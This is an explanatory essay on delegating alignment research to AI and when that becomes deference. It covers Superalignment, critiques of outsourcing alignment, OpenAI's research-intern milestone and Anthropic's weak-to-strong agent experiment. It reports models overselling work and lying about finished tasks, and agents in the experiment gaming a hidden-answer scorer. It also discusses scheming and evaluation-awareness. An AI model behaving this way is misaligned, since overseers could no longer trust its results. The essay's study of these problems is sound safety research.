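# Delegating alignment research to AI and deferring to AI judgment

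## Delegation, deference and what counts as a check

Alignment research involves making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and finding out whether they do. The failures it deals with include deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named all three as common failures in an August 2026 study. Some alignment research is theoretical. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that much of the rest is like any other machine-learning work, in that people write and debug large programs, find computing power and collect good training data. They also build and run tests, and read many transcripts of what the models did.

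AI systems already do much of this work. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude was writing almost all of the research code, running standard evaluations mostly on its own, and doing most of the transcript reading.

The simplest reason to delegate alignment research to AI is a shortage of researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says that there are far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. They would like AI to take the well-specified problems so that people can spend more time on the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgment. The other reason is speed. AI systems that can do safety research can also do research on making AI more capable, and developers have a strong incentive to use them for that. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of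 talk on automating alignment*, describes a bad outcome in which enormous numbers of AIs advance capabilities while safety research depends on a few slow humans. Some developers conclude that AI labour will eventually be necessary for safety work, not just useful.

### Delegation, deference and unchecked work

People delegate a piece of research when they let an AI do it but use the result only if it passes a check that could catch a serious error. They defer to the AI when they cannot check whether a conclusion is right and rely on it because the AI reached it.

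A check on an AI's work must be something that would have given a different result if the work had been wrong. It can be a person, a program that verifies proofs, or a set of questions whose answers the AI never saw. A senior researcher who reads a forty-page report, finds it convincing and approves it has checked it only if a wrong report would have convinced her less, and some kinds of errors would not have made it less convincing.

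In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes checks on an output from checks on the process that produced it. The second kind needs some care because it can include checks that don't examine the work itself. Rereading an AI's experiment logs or rerunning its steps may expose a mistake in the work at hand, but studying how the AI behaves on other tasks only gives people a reason to trust it. That can be a good reason, and most people rely on structural engineers in roughly the same way, but relying on it is still deference.

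Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems its researchers do not trust, uses the word much more broadly. In its *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, deferring means that AIs do virtually all of the work of building their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. Some people call this a "hand off". Full deference means both trusting the AI for everything and having lost control of it, so that people would be in trouble if it were badly misaligned. Both trust and loss of control come in degrees. A company might defer in some domains that are hard to check while humans keep doing the work in others, or defer on a handful of tasks and verify the rest. Redwood Research expects such partial deference to matter well before anyone defers on everything.

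People can also defer to an AI's final answer while restricting what it may do as it works. An agent in a sandbox with no internet access cannot do much damage, but its conclusion may still be wrong, and the sandbox does not give anyone a way to check it.

Then there is work that people could check and did not. An AI labels five thousand transcripts, its supervisors are busy, and the totals go into a report. From outside this looks just like deference: people use a result, and nobody has found anything wrong with it. The remedies have little in common, though. Unchecked work needs hours, which means more reviewers, a slower schedule or at least a random sample. More hours do nothing for work that is beyond checking, because a reviewer with a free month is no better placed than one with a free afternoon. For that, people need a new way of checking, or the willingness to leave the result unused.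 (Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided, often with the help of other AI systems.)

The amount of unchecked research will probably grow. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, note that agents can produce research faster than people can, and that reviewers under pressure to keep up will catch fewer mistakes. People could have an AI pick the few most important papers and then check those properly, but they would be deferring to the AI on which papers to check. This works if the AI picks well, which people cannot easily judge without time to read everything.

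### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

How much people can check depends a lot on the task. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Writing the code for an alignment experiment is mostly crisp, because people can check whether the program loads the right model, sends it the right questions and saves the replies. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives scoping a research project as an example.

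Many fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can recognize a photograph of a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Alignment researchers can just as easily recognize bad behavior in a transcript where a model deletes a user's file and then reports that all went well.

A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Having several people review the same work tends to average out random errors, but it doesn't correct a flaw they all share. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves to travel through and widely accepted without evidence. Their alignment example is deciding how much an experiment on a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have some fault, reveals about whether the next full-scale model is dangerous. Researchers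 have to judge how much weight to give the experiment, with no standard reference to consult. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith draws a related distinction between empirical alignment research and conceptual research, which is evaluated mainly by humans thinking about it. He regards that as a comparatively weak method of evaluation.

A task is "outcome-gradable" if a fixed measurement can score its result without anyone judging the reasoning behind it. Wen and colleagues give the example of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Their measure is "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers to learn from. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and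 the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct answers. A method that brings it to 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Wen and colleagues say that most alignment research today is not like this. Leike is more hopeful. He lists several areas in which researchers have found ways to measure progress, and he says that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of research time. These views are compatible, because even when a method can be scored, whether the score tracks anything people care about is still a fuzzy question. Researchers can spend very little time on that question and still get it wrong.

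Even crisp tasks involve judgment calls. When an AI does automated red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), it has to choose which bad behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret the model's behaviour and what to report. A reviewer who only confirms that the code runs has not checked any of these choices.

### Scheming and honest error

An AI schemes when it strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming research assistant might weaken the test that people meant to use on it. Scheming is a particular problem for people who rely on track records, because a schemer has good reason to do well on whatever they check.

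An AI can be wrong without hiding anything. Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside throughout their argument and still expect serious errors to go undetected. In one of their examples, a research agent writes a test for scheming and, with no intent to sabotage it, names the file scheming_test.py. A model that sees the file name has a strong hint that it is being tested and may behave better than it otherwise would. A human researcher would be unlikely to make such a silly mistake, so a human reviewer may not think to look for it.

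Much of what current models do falls between the two. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for the extreme case of impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. Cheating a test is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It is hardly honest, but it does not require a long-running hidden objective, so a model can do it occasionally and still count as non-scheming under the definition above.

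It matters whether an AI is scheming or making honest errors because the two call for different defences. Guarding against a schemer takes containment, monitoring and tests that it cannot recognise as tests. Catching honest errors takes reviewers who know the subject, replication and, where they exist, answer keys. Showing convincingly that an AI is not scheming would not reduce its honest errors. Redwood Research guesses that, if people come to defer to AIs on nearly everything, somewhat more of the risk on the default path comes from AIs that are not aligned, wise or competent enough for the job than from schemers. For a careful developer with months to spare, it guesses that most of the remaining risk is probably from scheming.

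### One deception test, four degrees of hand-over

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model deceives users. It plans a test in which the model does small office jobs, some of them rigged to fail, and a user then asks how the jobs went. The company can choose how much of this work it delegates to an AI.

**The AI writes the code.** This is delegation as long as somebody checks the work. People can read the code, and they can run the test on a model they have trained to lie and see whether the lies show up in the results. They may miss a telltale file name, but anyone who notices it can see that it is a mistake.

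**The AI runs the test and scores it.** It has now labelled five thousand transcripts "deceptive" or "honest", and a person rereads a hundred of them at random. If the AI has mislabelled one transcript in a hundred, the sample has about a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake. If it has mislabelled one in a thousand, the chance falls to about 10%, which is a problem if the company is looking for rare deception. The remaining 4,900 labels are unchecked, but a person could check them by reading more transcripts. Readers will disagree about some borderline cases, but a person could label nearly all of the transcripts well.

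**The AI judges whether the test measures deception.** It reports that the test is sound, and that a model with a good score is honest. A reviewer can object that the model may have recognised the rigged jobs as a test, or may not have noticed that the job had failed, in which case its false report was a mistake rather than a lie. People can investigate some of these doubts. Leike recounts that Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being evaluated, and the model ended up both less aware and less misaligned. So people can still rule out some wrong answers, but they cannot confirm the right one. That would require observing how the model behaves when deception would benefit it and the stakes are real, which nobody can safely arrange for a system able to do serious harm. The model that people trained to lie helps less here than it did with the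 code, because it shows only that the test catches that particular model.

At this point, a person stops being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. People have not yet lost this ability entirely, since they can still read and understand what today's models write. Leike says that once they cannot, the work will feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

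**The AI decides whether the model is safe to release.** The AI now combines the deception test with all the other evidence into an overall safety assessment, a judgment of how likely the model is to be dangerous. If it answers no, it can often cite something people can check, such as a transcript or a failed test. A yes is harder to check because it means nothing in the evidence is serious enough to prevent release, and there is the same doubt about what each test measures. An event that proved the yes wrong would come only after release.

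Keeping the final decision in human hands does not necessarily help. If managers decide on release themselves but rely on an AI's assurance that the test measures deception, they have still deferred to the AI on the judgment that their decision depends on.

### Three questions to ask of a hand-over

Descriptions of automated research often include the claim that humans "remained in the loop" or "reviewed the outputs", which fits every version of the deception test above. Three blunter questions are more informative.

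- What did people hand over?
- What would have exposed a serious error?
- What did they take on trust?

An error is serious if knowing about it would have changed what people did with the result. The middle question is hypothetical because a reviewer's finding no errors is weak evidence if she would have found none even if there were some. It therefore matters whether there was a mechanism for catching them, such as a hidden answer key, a second team that repeats the experiment, or a sample large enough to contain the mistake. The last question covers whatever the mechanism would miss, including assumptions that nobody recognized as assumptions at the time.

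When the company hands over only the coding and the scoring, its trial on the lying model would expose broken code, and its check of a hundred labels would expose frequent mislabelling. It takes the other 4,900 labels on trust. It also relies on its own staff's belief, formed without AI input, that rigged office jobs reveal deception. If it asks an AI next month to vouch for that belief, the same project will involve delegating the code, leaving most of the labels unchecked and deferring to the AI on what the test means.

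## The plan to build an automated alignment researcher, 2022 to 2026

The best-known plan to delegate alignment research to AI dates from March 2022, when Jan Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI. On his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, he called it a "minimal viable product for alignment", after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Leike thought people might not need to solve alignment once and for all, which they may be unable to do. They could instead build an AI system capable enough to speed up alignment research and aligned enough to do it safely, and its research would help them align the next, more capable system.

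Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. It would not need the internet, and it could withhold some of what it knew as long as it sometimes told people something useful. Leike said that the AI of 2022 was nowhere near good enough. Once it was, people could ask it for a hundred ideas, or a million, and pick the best themselves, possibly with help from AI they trusted. This would be delegation, and it would depend on people being able to tell which ideas are good.

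### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI turned the idea into a programme called Superalignment, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist at the time. They gave themselves four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Leike explained the plan to Daniel Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. The team had about twenty people, and he doubted it would ever exceed a hundred. He expected most of the labour to come from the equivalent of millions of AI workers.

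Leike sorted the work into two kinds. The first was ordinary machine-learning research, such as writing and running experiments and looking at the results. He expected the whole field to automate that anyway. The second was everything particular to alignment, including deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight, how to make progress on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and what to do next after finishing a paper. Superalignment's job was to automate this second, fuzzier kind, where Leike said experts disagreed a lot about the most promising directions.

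He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks so that researchers would get 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much done. If people do only one task in a hundred, and all tasks take about the same time, the same people can get through a hundred times as many.

This assumes that checking takes no time. Suppose checking a piece of research takes a tenth as long as doing it. For every 100 hours' worth of research, people who have automated 99% of it spend 1 hour on their own share and 9.9 hours checking the rest, so they are about nine times as productive as before. If they automate 99.9%, they are still not quite ten times as productive. To become a hundred times as productive, they would have to check the AI's work in less than 1% of the time it would have taken them to do it.

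Leike told Filan that people could not review all the work of millions of AI researchers, and would miss important bugs if they tried. AI assistants would have to help check it, and people could review a random sample. He also wanted to be ready for AI that improved very quickly, and that might require automated researchers that did thousands of years' worth of work every week. Even at one thousand years' worth a week, each member of a team of thirty would have more than 1,700 weeks of research to review each week.

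Leike hoped to make the AI safer by giving it small, self-contained tasks, so that it would not need long-term goals of its own. It might write the code for one experiment, or read one paper and suggest what to try next. Filan objected that nobody can choose a good next experiment without the whole project in mind. Leike replied that people could put the broader goals into the prompt and then judge whether each suggestion seemed better than anything they could have thought of. He accepted that an AI trained this way might be less capable than one trained on how whole projects turned out. A company selling a chatbot might not be able to accept that, but an automated alignment researcher only has to be useful to the people who built it.

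### Is judging research easier than doing it?

Leike's answer to Filan relies on a premise he has defended for years, that evaluating work is easier than producing it. This is obviously true for some tasks. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly check whether the site works.

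Leike thinks alignment research is also easier to evaluate than to do, and he told 80,000 Hours that this was one reason to expect a lot of leverage from automating it. He said it is much easier to read a paper and see that it has a good idea and convincing experiments than to come up with the idea and run the experiments, though he did not claim that evaluation is easy.

AI can also make judging easier. People are bad at finding bugs in code. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike pointed out that once a second model has flagged a possible bug, a person can confirm it far more easily than she could have found it. She only has to check the flagged line instead of the whole program. In recursive reward modelling, people first train an assistant on the easier job of criticising, then use it to help them supervise a system that does something harder, and then repeat the process.

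This only works if the assistant reports the problems it can detect. Leike described a way to test that. Researchers make a copy of an answer with a subtle flaw added, then show one of the two versions at random to a reviewer, with or without AI help. Because they know which version is flawed, they can count how often the reviewer notices, even on tasks where nobody knows the perfect answer. They can also train a model to tell the two versions apart, and compare how often it succeeds with how often it mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. Leike called the difference the "discriminator-critique gap". If the gap is large, the model often leaves out flaws it can detect, and people who rely on its critiques will miss them.

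Filan worried that an assistant might learn to write critiques that merely sound good. People who used it would then get better at picking out work that sounds good, and would train the next assistant on their choices. Leike agreed that this was one of the main problems his team had to solve. He proposed deliberately training a deceptive model to see whether the oversight caught it.

He was less keen on experiments in which non-experts do a task with AI help and experts then grade the result. In alignment, he said, the experts might be wrong too. His team had also tried this a little, asking people who could not program to find problems in code with an assistant's help, and "they didn't even know how to ask the right questions".

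### The client who cannot judge

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023), begins with a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks nearly everyone who tries to outsource alignment will end up in the client's position.

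Wentworth argues that making the expert better does not help a client who does not know what to ask for. The expert may deliver something that looks right and hide the problems, or the two may wrongly believe they understand each other. Such a client probably would not have hired a real expert in the first place, because recognising one takes some expertise. People face that same problem with AI when they decide which answers to reward in training.

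In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan, and the model answers yes. An interpretability team correctly reports that the model is not trying to deceive anyone and is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved and trusts the answer. Nobody asks whether the answer depends on how good the plan is, and it does not. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

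Wentworth adds that people cannot fix such failures by trial and error if they never find out about them. Better software might help them avoid some mistakes, but its designers would need to know which mistakes to look for. He therefore advises anyone who hopes to outsource alignment to learn more about it first, especially the hard parts, and says that even a partial understanding helps.

Leike had partly answered this in 2022, when he wrote that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they will not adopt good proposals from human researchers either. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that avoiding AI avoids the problem. But people may also accept bad proposals. One participant in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* on the forum LessWrong expected this, because an informal argument can look good and have a hidden flaw. Another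 noted that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but are not very likely to have been chosen for looking safe when they are not.

A later review of Wentworth's post replies more directly. The reviewer says that Wentworth does not really engage with the idea that checking is easier than producing, and that people can understand many ideas they would never have had themselves. Developers could also train an AI to explain its work clearly as well as to get it right, but the reviewer cautions that amateurs at alignment could not easily tell whether the training had carried over to alignment research. The reviewer thinks that a reckless developer would just ask its AI for a plan and get a reckless one, but that a cautious developer could still get something out of the plan to automate alignment research by going one step at a time and reflecting at length on each proposal.

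A year later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was about how easy it is to check things. He said that if he researched almost anything in his house, such as his keyboard or his refrigerator, he would find a flaw that he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that customers do not notice. He expected outsourced alignment research to have the same problem, although he still gave it a significant chance of working.

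Several people replied that Wentworth was addressing a different claim from Christiano's, which is that checking is easier than producing, not that checking is easy. Someone who buys a refrigerator with a hidden fault is still much better off than if she had tried to build one. Wentworth answered, in the LessWrong discussion of his post, that with dangerous AI a single exception is enough to make outsourcing unsafe. If people's survival depends on a system having some property, and they cannot check for that property, then they cannot safely outsource the system's alignment, however easy everything else about it is to check. This seems right to me only if "cannot check" is taken literally, since a check that nearly always works would change the odds a great deal.

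### Far more bad proposals than good ones

In the LessWrong discussion of Leike's 2022 proposal, one critic also made a more mathematical objection. Of all possible ten-page documents, a human reviewer would consider some to be good alignment proposals, but only some of those would actually be good. The critic argued that every extra condition shrinks the set of documents enormously, so only a tiny fraction of the proposals that look good actually are.

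Another participant supposed, using made-up numbers, that 2^200 possible documents look like promising proposals and 2^100 of them are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have one chance in 2^100 of being correct, or about one in 10^30. Picking the most promising ones would not help, because all of them already look promising. More time for review would help a little. The participant guessed that a reviewer who studied each proposal for five years might cut the persuasive ones to 2^150, which would still leave about a quadrillion for every correct one.

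But people don't write proposals by choosing at random from all the persuasive ones. A defender of Leike's plan pointed out that the argument applies equally to human researchers, and would mean that almost all human work that looks good is bad. The participant who gave the numbers had already allowed for this by saying that people who are trying to find the truth explore only a tiny part of the space, and that most of what they find persuasive there is true. The critic replied that a person who writes a proposal can also observe how she arrived at it, and so can trust the process as well as the result. An AI might reason so differently from people that it would find it easier to fake a humanlike line of argument than to follow one.

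If the reason to believe human proposals is that the people making them are looking for the truth, the same reason would have to hold for an AI's proposals. People who believed the AI's proposals for that reason would be deferring to it.

If developers reward the AI for proposals that reviewers like, they also reward it for fooling reviewers whenever that is easier than being right. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Picking the best of a million ideas carries the same risk, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong idea whose flaw reviewers will miss. One participant suggested training the AI to imitate existing alignment research instead. It would then have no more reason to fool anyone than today's researchers do, and it could still speed up the work.

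The two sides also disagreed about which field alignment most resembles. The plan's defenders placed alignment somewhere between fields that rest on complicated judgments and fields like mathematics and physics, where recognising a good result is far easier than finding one. Their critic answered that checking is easy in mathematics because mathematicians have precise definitions, which alignment researchers mostly lack. Someone else gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers may have put ten times as much effort into learning to recognise a good cipher as into designing AES, and they still cannot prove that it is secure.

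Leike defended a weaker form of the premise. He thought people were unlikely to reliably reject bad proposals without AI help, though he was not certain they would fail when the proposals came from the first AI systems able to do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic about people with AI assistants. He also said that rejecting bad proposals matters much more than accepting every good one, because people can always use more computing power to generate more proposals.

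### How many bad proposals get through

Suppose that an AI submits 10,000 alignment proposals and 1% of them are good. Even if reviewers accept 90% of the good proposals and just 5% of the bad ones, they will accept 90 good proposals and 495 bad ones, so only about 15% of what they accept will be good.

Now suppose they accept only 0.1% of the bad proposals. About ten bad ones get through alongside the 90 good ones, so 90% of what they accept is good. Reviewing may be far easier than research in both cases. A reviewer might need an afternoon to judge a proposal that would have taken her a year to write, and still wrongly accept one bad proposal in twenty. The outcome depends on how often people accept bad work, which we can't infer from the claim that judging is easier than producing.

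| Share of submitted proposals that are good | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |

The third row supports Leike's remark about computing power. These reviewers reject nine in ten good proposals but accept almost no bad ones. To end up with 90 good proposals, they need the AI to write nine times as many proposals, which may not take much computing power. But their strictness must keep out bad proposals too. If they rejected 90% of the good proposals and still accepted 0.1% of the bad ones, only half of what they accepted would be good.

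The reviewers in the last row are as good as those in the second, but the AI's proposals are worse, so more than half of the proposals they accept are bad. An AI that learns to please its reviewers could do more damage, because they would also accept a larger share of its bad proposals.

Reviewers can reject a proposal they do not understand or ask for a simpler version, so the danger comes from flawed proposals that they mistakenly think they understand. Nobody knows how often this happens with alignment proposals. To measure it, researchers would need a set of proposals already known to be good or bad. They can plant flaws in proposals, as Leike suggested, but only the kinds that they or their AI systems know how to make.

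### Where the plan stops being delegation

Under Leike's plan, people are still delegating when they read the AI's suggestions before using them or confirm a flaw that an AI assistant points out. Once the AI produces far more than anyone can read, people leave most of its work unchecked, but only because they lack the time.

The plan requires people to defer to AI once more time would no longer help them. Leike expected the first automated researcher to work out how to align a better version of itself, which would do the same for the next, until some later system could do research very different from today's. He did not expect the first one to solve the alignment of superintelligence. He hoped the later research might include formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system has some property. People could check such a proof, but it would help only if the property was the one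 they cared about. Leike said he did not know what a solution would look like and did not think anyone else did.

Without such a proof, people would have to decide whether to trust the automated researcher. Much of Superalignment's research was about how to make that decision. The team planned to look inside the model for signs of deception, and to deliberately train deceptive models to see whether its tests could tell them from honest ones. Leike called these validation methods and wanted to keep them out of training so that the AI would not learn to pass them. The methods might well expose a researcher that was lying, but they probably would not detect one that was honestly mistaken about how to align its successor.

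Leike was open about this, although he did not call it deference. He told Filan that the critical question was how people would know whether they could trust the system with the work. He wanted humans to stay in control even when they were "long past really being able to understand everything they're doing". He also worried that the answer might be unclear, with a company thinking its system was probably aligned while a few experts still had doubts and every week of delay cost the company a lot of money.

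### From Superalignment to a research intern

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team before it could find out whether its plan would work. Leike went to Anthropic.

OpenAI kept the goal of automating research but widened it to AI research in general. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets in October 2025 of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. Leike had wanted his automated alignment researcher to be mostly finished by about mid-2026, if AI had become capable enough by then.

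OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. That is a lot of work to delegate, but far short of 99.9% of all tasks. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

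The agents also needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The figures are therefore least informative about fuzzy research, where success is hardest to judge. They also don't measure how often an agent went wrong without anyone noticing, since people intervene only when they notice something worth correcting or steering.

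OpenAI now describes alignment as one of several uses for an automated researcher, and says that an AI that can do AI research can also do alignment research. It is more cautious than Leike was in 2023, saying that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published his own post at the same time, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

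The target is still March 2028. OpenAI says its automated researcher will work under human supervision, but it has not explained how the supervisors would check a conclusion about alignment that they could not have reached themselves.

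## Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with research graded by a score

In April 2026 Anthropic tested a small version of Leike's plan on a problem its researchers already had the answers to. Nine AI agents spent five days inventing ways to train a model, while a program scored their attempts against an answer key the agents could not see. Leike and four others wrote up the experiment.

The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, also came from Superalignment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed it at OpenAI.

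### A weak teacher and a strong student

Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate the answers. This works as long as people can tell which answers are good, but they can't usefully rate a million lines of code they don't understand. Burns and colleagues wanted to know how much a model could learn from such poor supervision. In place of people, they used a small model that was clearly worse at the task than the model it was training.

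Researchers first train the small model on correct answers and have it label a new set of examples. They then train a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers to measure the ceiling, which is how well the larger model could have done with labels without mistakes.

The student may not copy all of its teacher's mistakes, because a large model has usually learned a lot about a task before anyone trains it to do that task. Burns and colleagues thought the teacher might only have to show the student which of its existing abilities to use. A teacher that often picks the wrong reply can still convey that the task is to pick the more helpful one. On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically performed about halfway between its teacher and the ceiling. Results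 were much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

As a formula, performance gap recovered (PGR) is:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is a score on the same test questions. With the teacher at 60% and the ceiling at 80%, as before, a PGR of 0.23 means the student gets 64.6% right, and a PGR of 0.97 means it gets 79.4%. A negative PGR means the student scored below its teacher.

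Researchers need the correct answers to calculate this, both to score the models and to train the one that sets the upper limit. People who supervise a system on work beyond their own ability will not have those answers. They could still use a training method that had done well in such experiments, but they would have to assume that it works as well when the teachers are people as it did when they were small models.

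Burns and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this. First, future models will probably know a lot about how people behave, so they may imitate human supervisors, including their errors, more readily than today's students imitate a small model. Second, today's models have learned from text by people who can already do the tasks. Superhuman abilities may be harder to draw out because a model may never have seen examples of them.

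### Nine agents and a hidden answer key

Wen and colleagues used two small, openly available Qwen models. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. Each training run took less than two hours, so an agent could try many ideas. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The researchers also prepared two tasks that involved judging whether maths solutions and code were correct.

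Two of the authors tried the main task first. They spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23.

The researchers then launched nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own sandbox, where it could write code, train models and analyse the results. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and uploaded code for the others to reuse. The researchers removed the correct answers from the sandboxes, so an agent could only test how well a method worked by sending predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Agents could make unlimited submissions.

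Each agent got a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, though Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. Agents did worse with more detailed instructions. When they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, they could not run a quick test of a doubtful assumption before building on it.

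The agents with starting directions reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined agent-hours. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison with the two researchers is uneven. They tuned existing methods, whereas the agents were given those methods as a starting point and could invent new ones. The agents also worked for much longer. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' 800. *takes on automating alignment*, an April 2026 post on LessWrong, suggests that people who ran as many experiments could have beaten the agents. That may be right, but it would have been expensive. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, puts its human researchers' pay at $150 an hour. At that rate, 800 hours of work would cost $120,000,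 excluding computing.

The 0.97 is also probably a little too high. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the best score partly reflects luck. If 100 models were equally good and their measured accuracy varied by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest score would on average be about 2.5 points above that model's true accuracy. With a gap of 20 points between teacher and ceiling, that would add about 0.13 to the PGR.

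### How one of the discovered methods works

Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive, but call a few alien. One of these is Overlap Density, which reached a PGR of 0.75. It picks out the teacher's more reliable labels without using any correct answers.

1. Run every training example through the student model before training it, and record the list of numbers with which the model represents that example internally. The model gives similar lists to examples it treats as similar, so the lists work like positions on a map.
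2. Train a simple classifier to guess the teacher's label from an example's position, and test it only on examples it has not seen. Give an example a higher score if the classifier can guess its label.
3. Find each example's nearest neighbours on the map. Raise its score if the teacher gave most of them the same label.
4. Raise the score further if the example has many close neighbours, and if the teacher was fairly sure of its label but not certain. The method favours a confidence of about 89%.
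5. Combine these scores, keep the top half of the examples with a balance between the two labels, and train the student on those.

Overlap Density is better at removing scattered mistakes than consistent ones. If the teacher prefers the more detailed reply in nine of ten very similar pairs and the shorter reply in the tenth, the tenth label is probably a mistake, and the method will tend to discard it. But if the teacher wrongly prefers the more detailed reply in all ten, its labels agree with one another, and the method will tend to keep them. This limitation matters if people are to replace the teacher, because their mistakes on hard-to-supervise tasks are consistent.

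### Cheating that raised the score

The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to game. In the coding task, for instance, they included equal numbers of right and wrong solutions at each difficulty level, so that a model could not do well by assuming that solutions to hard problems were wrong. They also collected solutions from many models so that one model's style would not reveal whether a solution was right.

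The agents found other shortcuts. In the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In the coding task, agents grouped the solutions by which model seemed to have written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Some agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others trained a model from many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score best, or inferred a few hidden answers from changes in the score.

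Running the code to find out whether it worked was cheating in this experiment, although it is normally an excellent test. The agents were supposed to find ways to train a student on a weak teacher's labels, and people supervising a superhuman system may have no such way to look up the answer. PGR depends only on the accuracy of the predictions, so it was just as high when an agent bypassed the teacher.

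The authors had not predicted any of these hacks. When they patched the tasks, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways.

The scorer could not have exposed the hacks, since they all raised the score. The researchers caught them, and Anthropic says they disqualified the entries but does not say how they found the hacks. A standard automated test, which tries a model on questions from a different source, would have missed some. Shortcuts usually stop working on such questions, but some of the shortcuts in maths and code also worked on the ones Wen and colleagues had included. The researchers therefore had the agents develop their methods on the chat task, which was harder to game, and kept maths and code for testing the finished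 methods.

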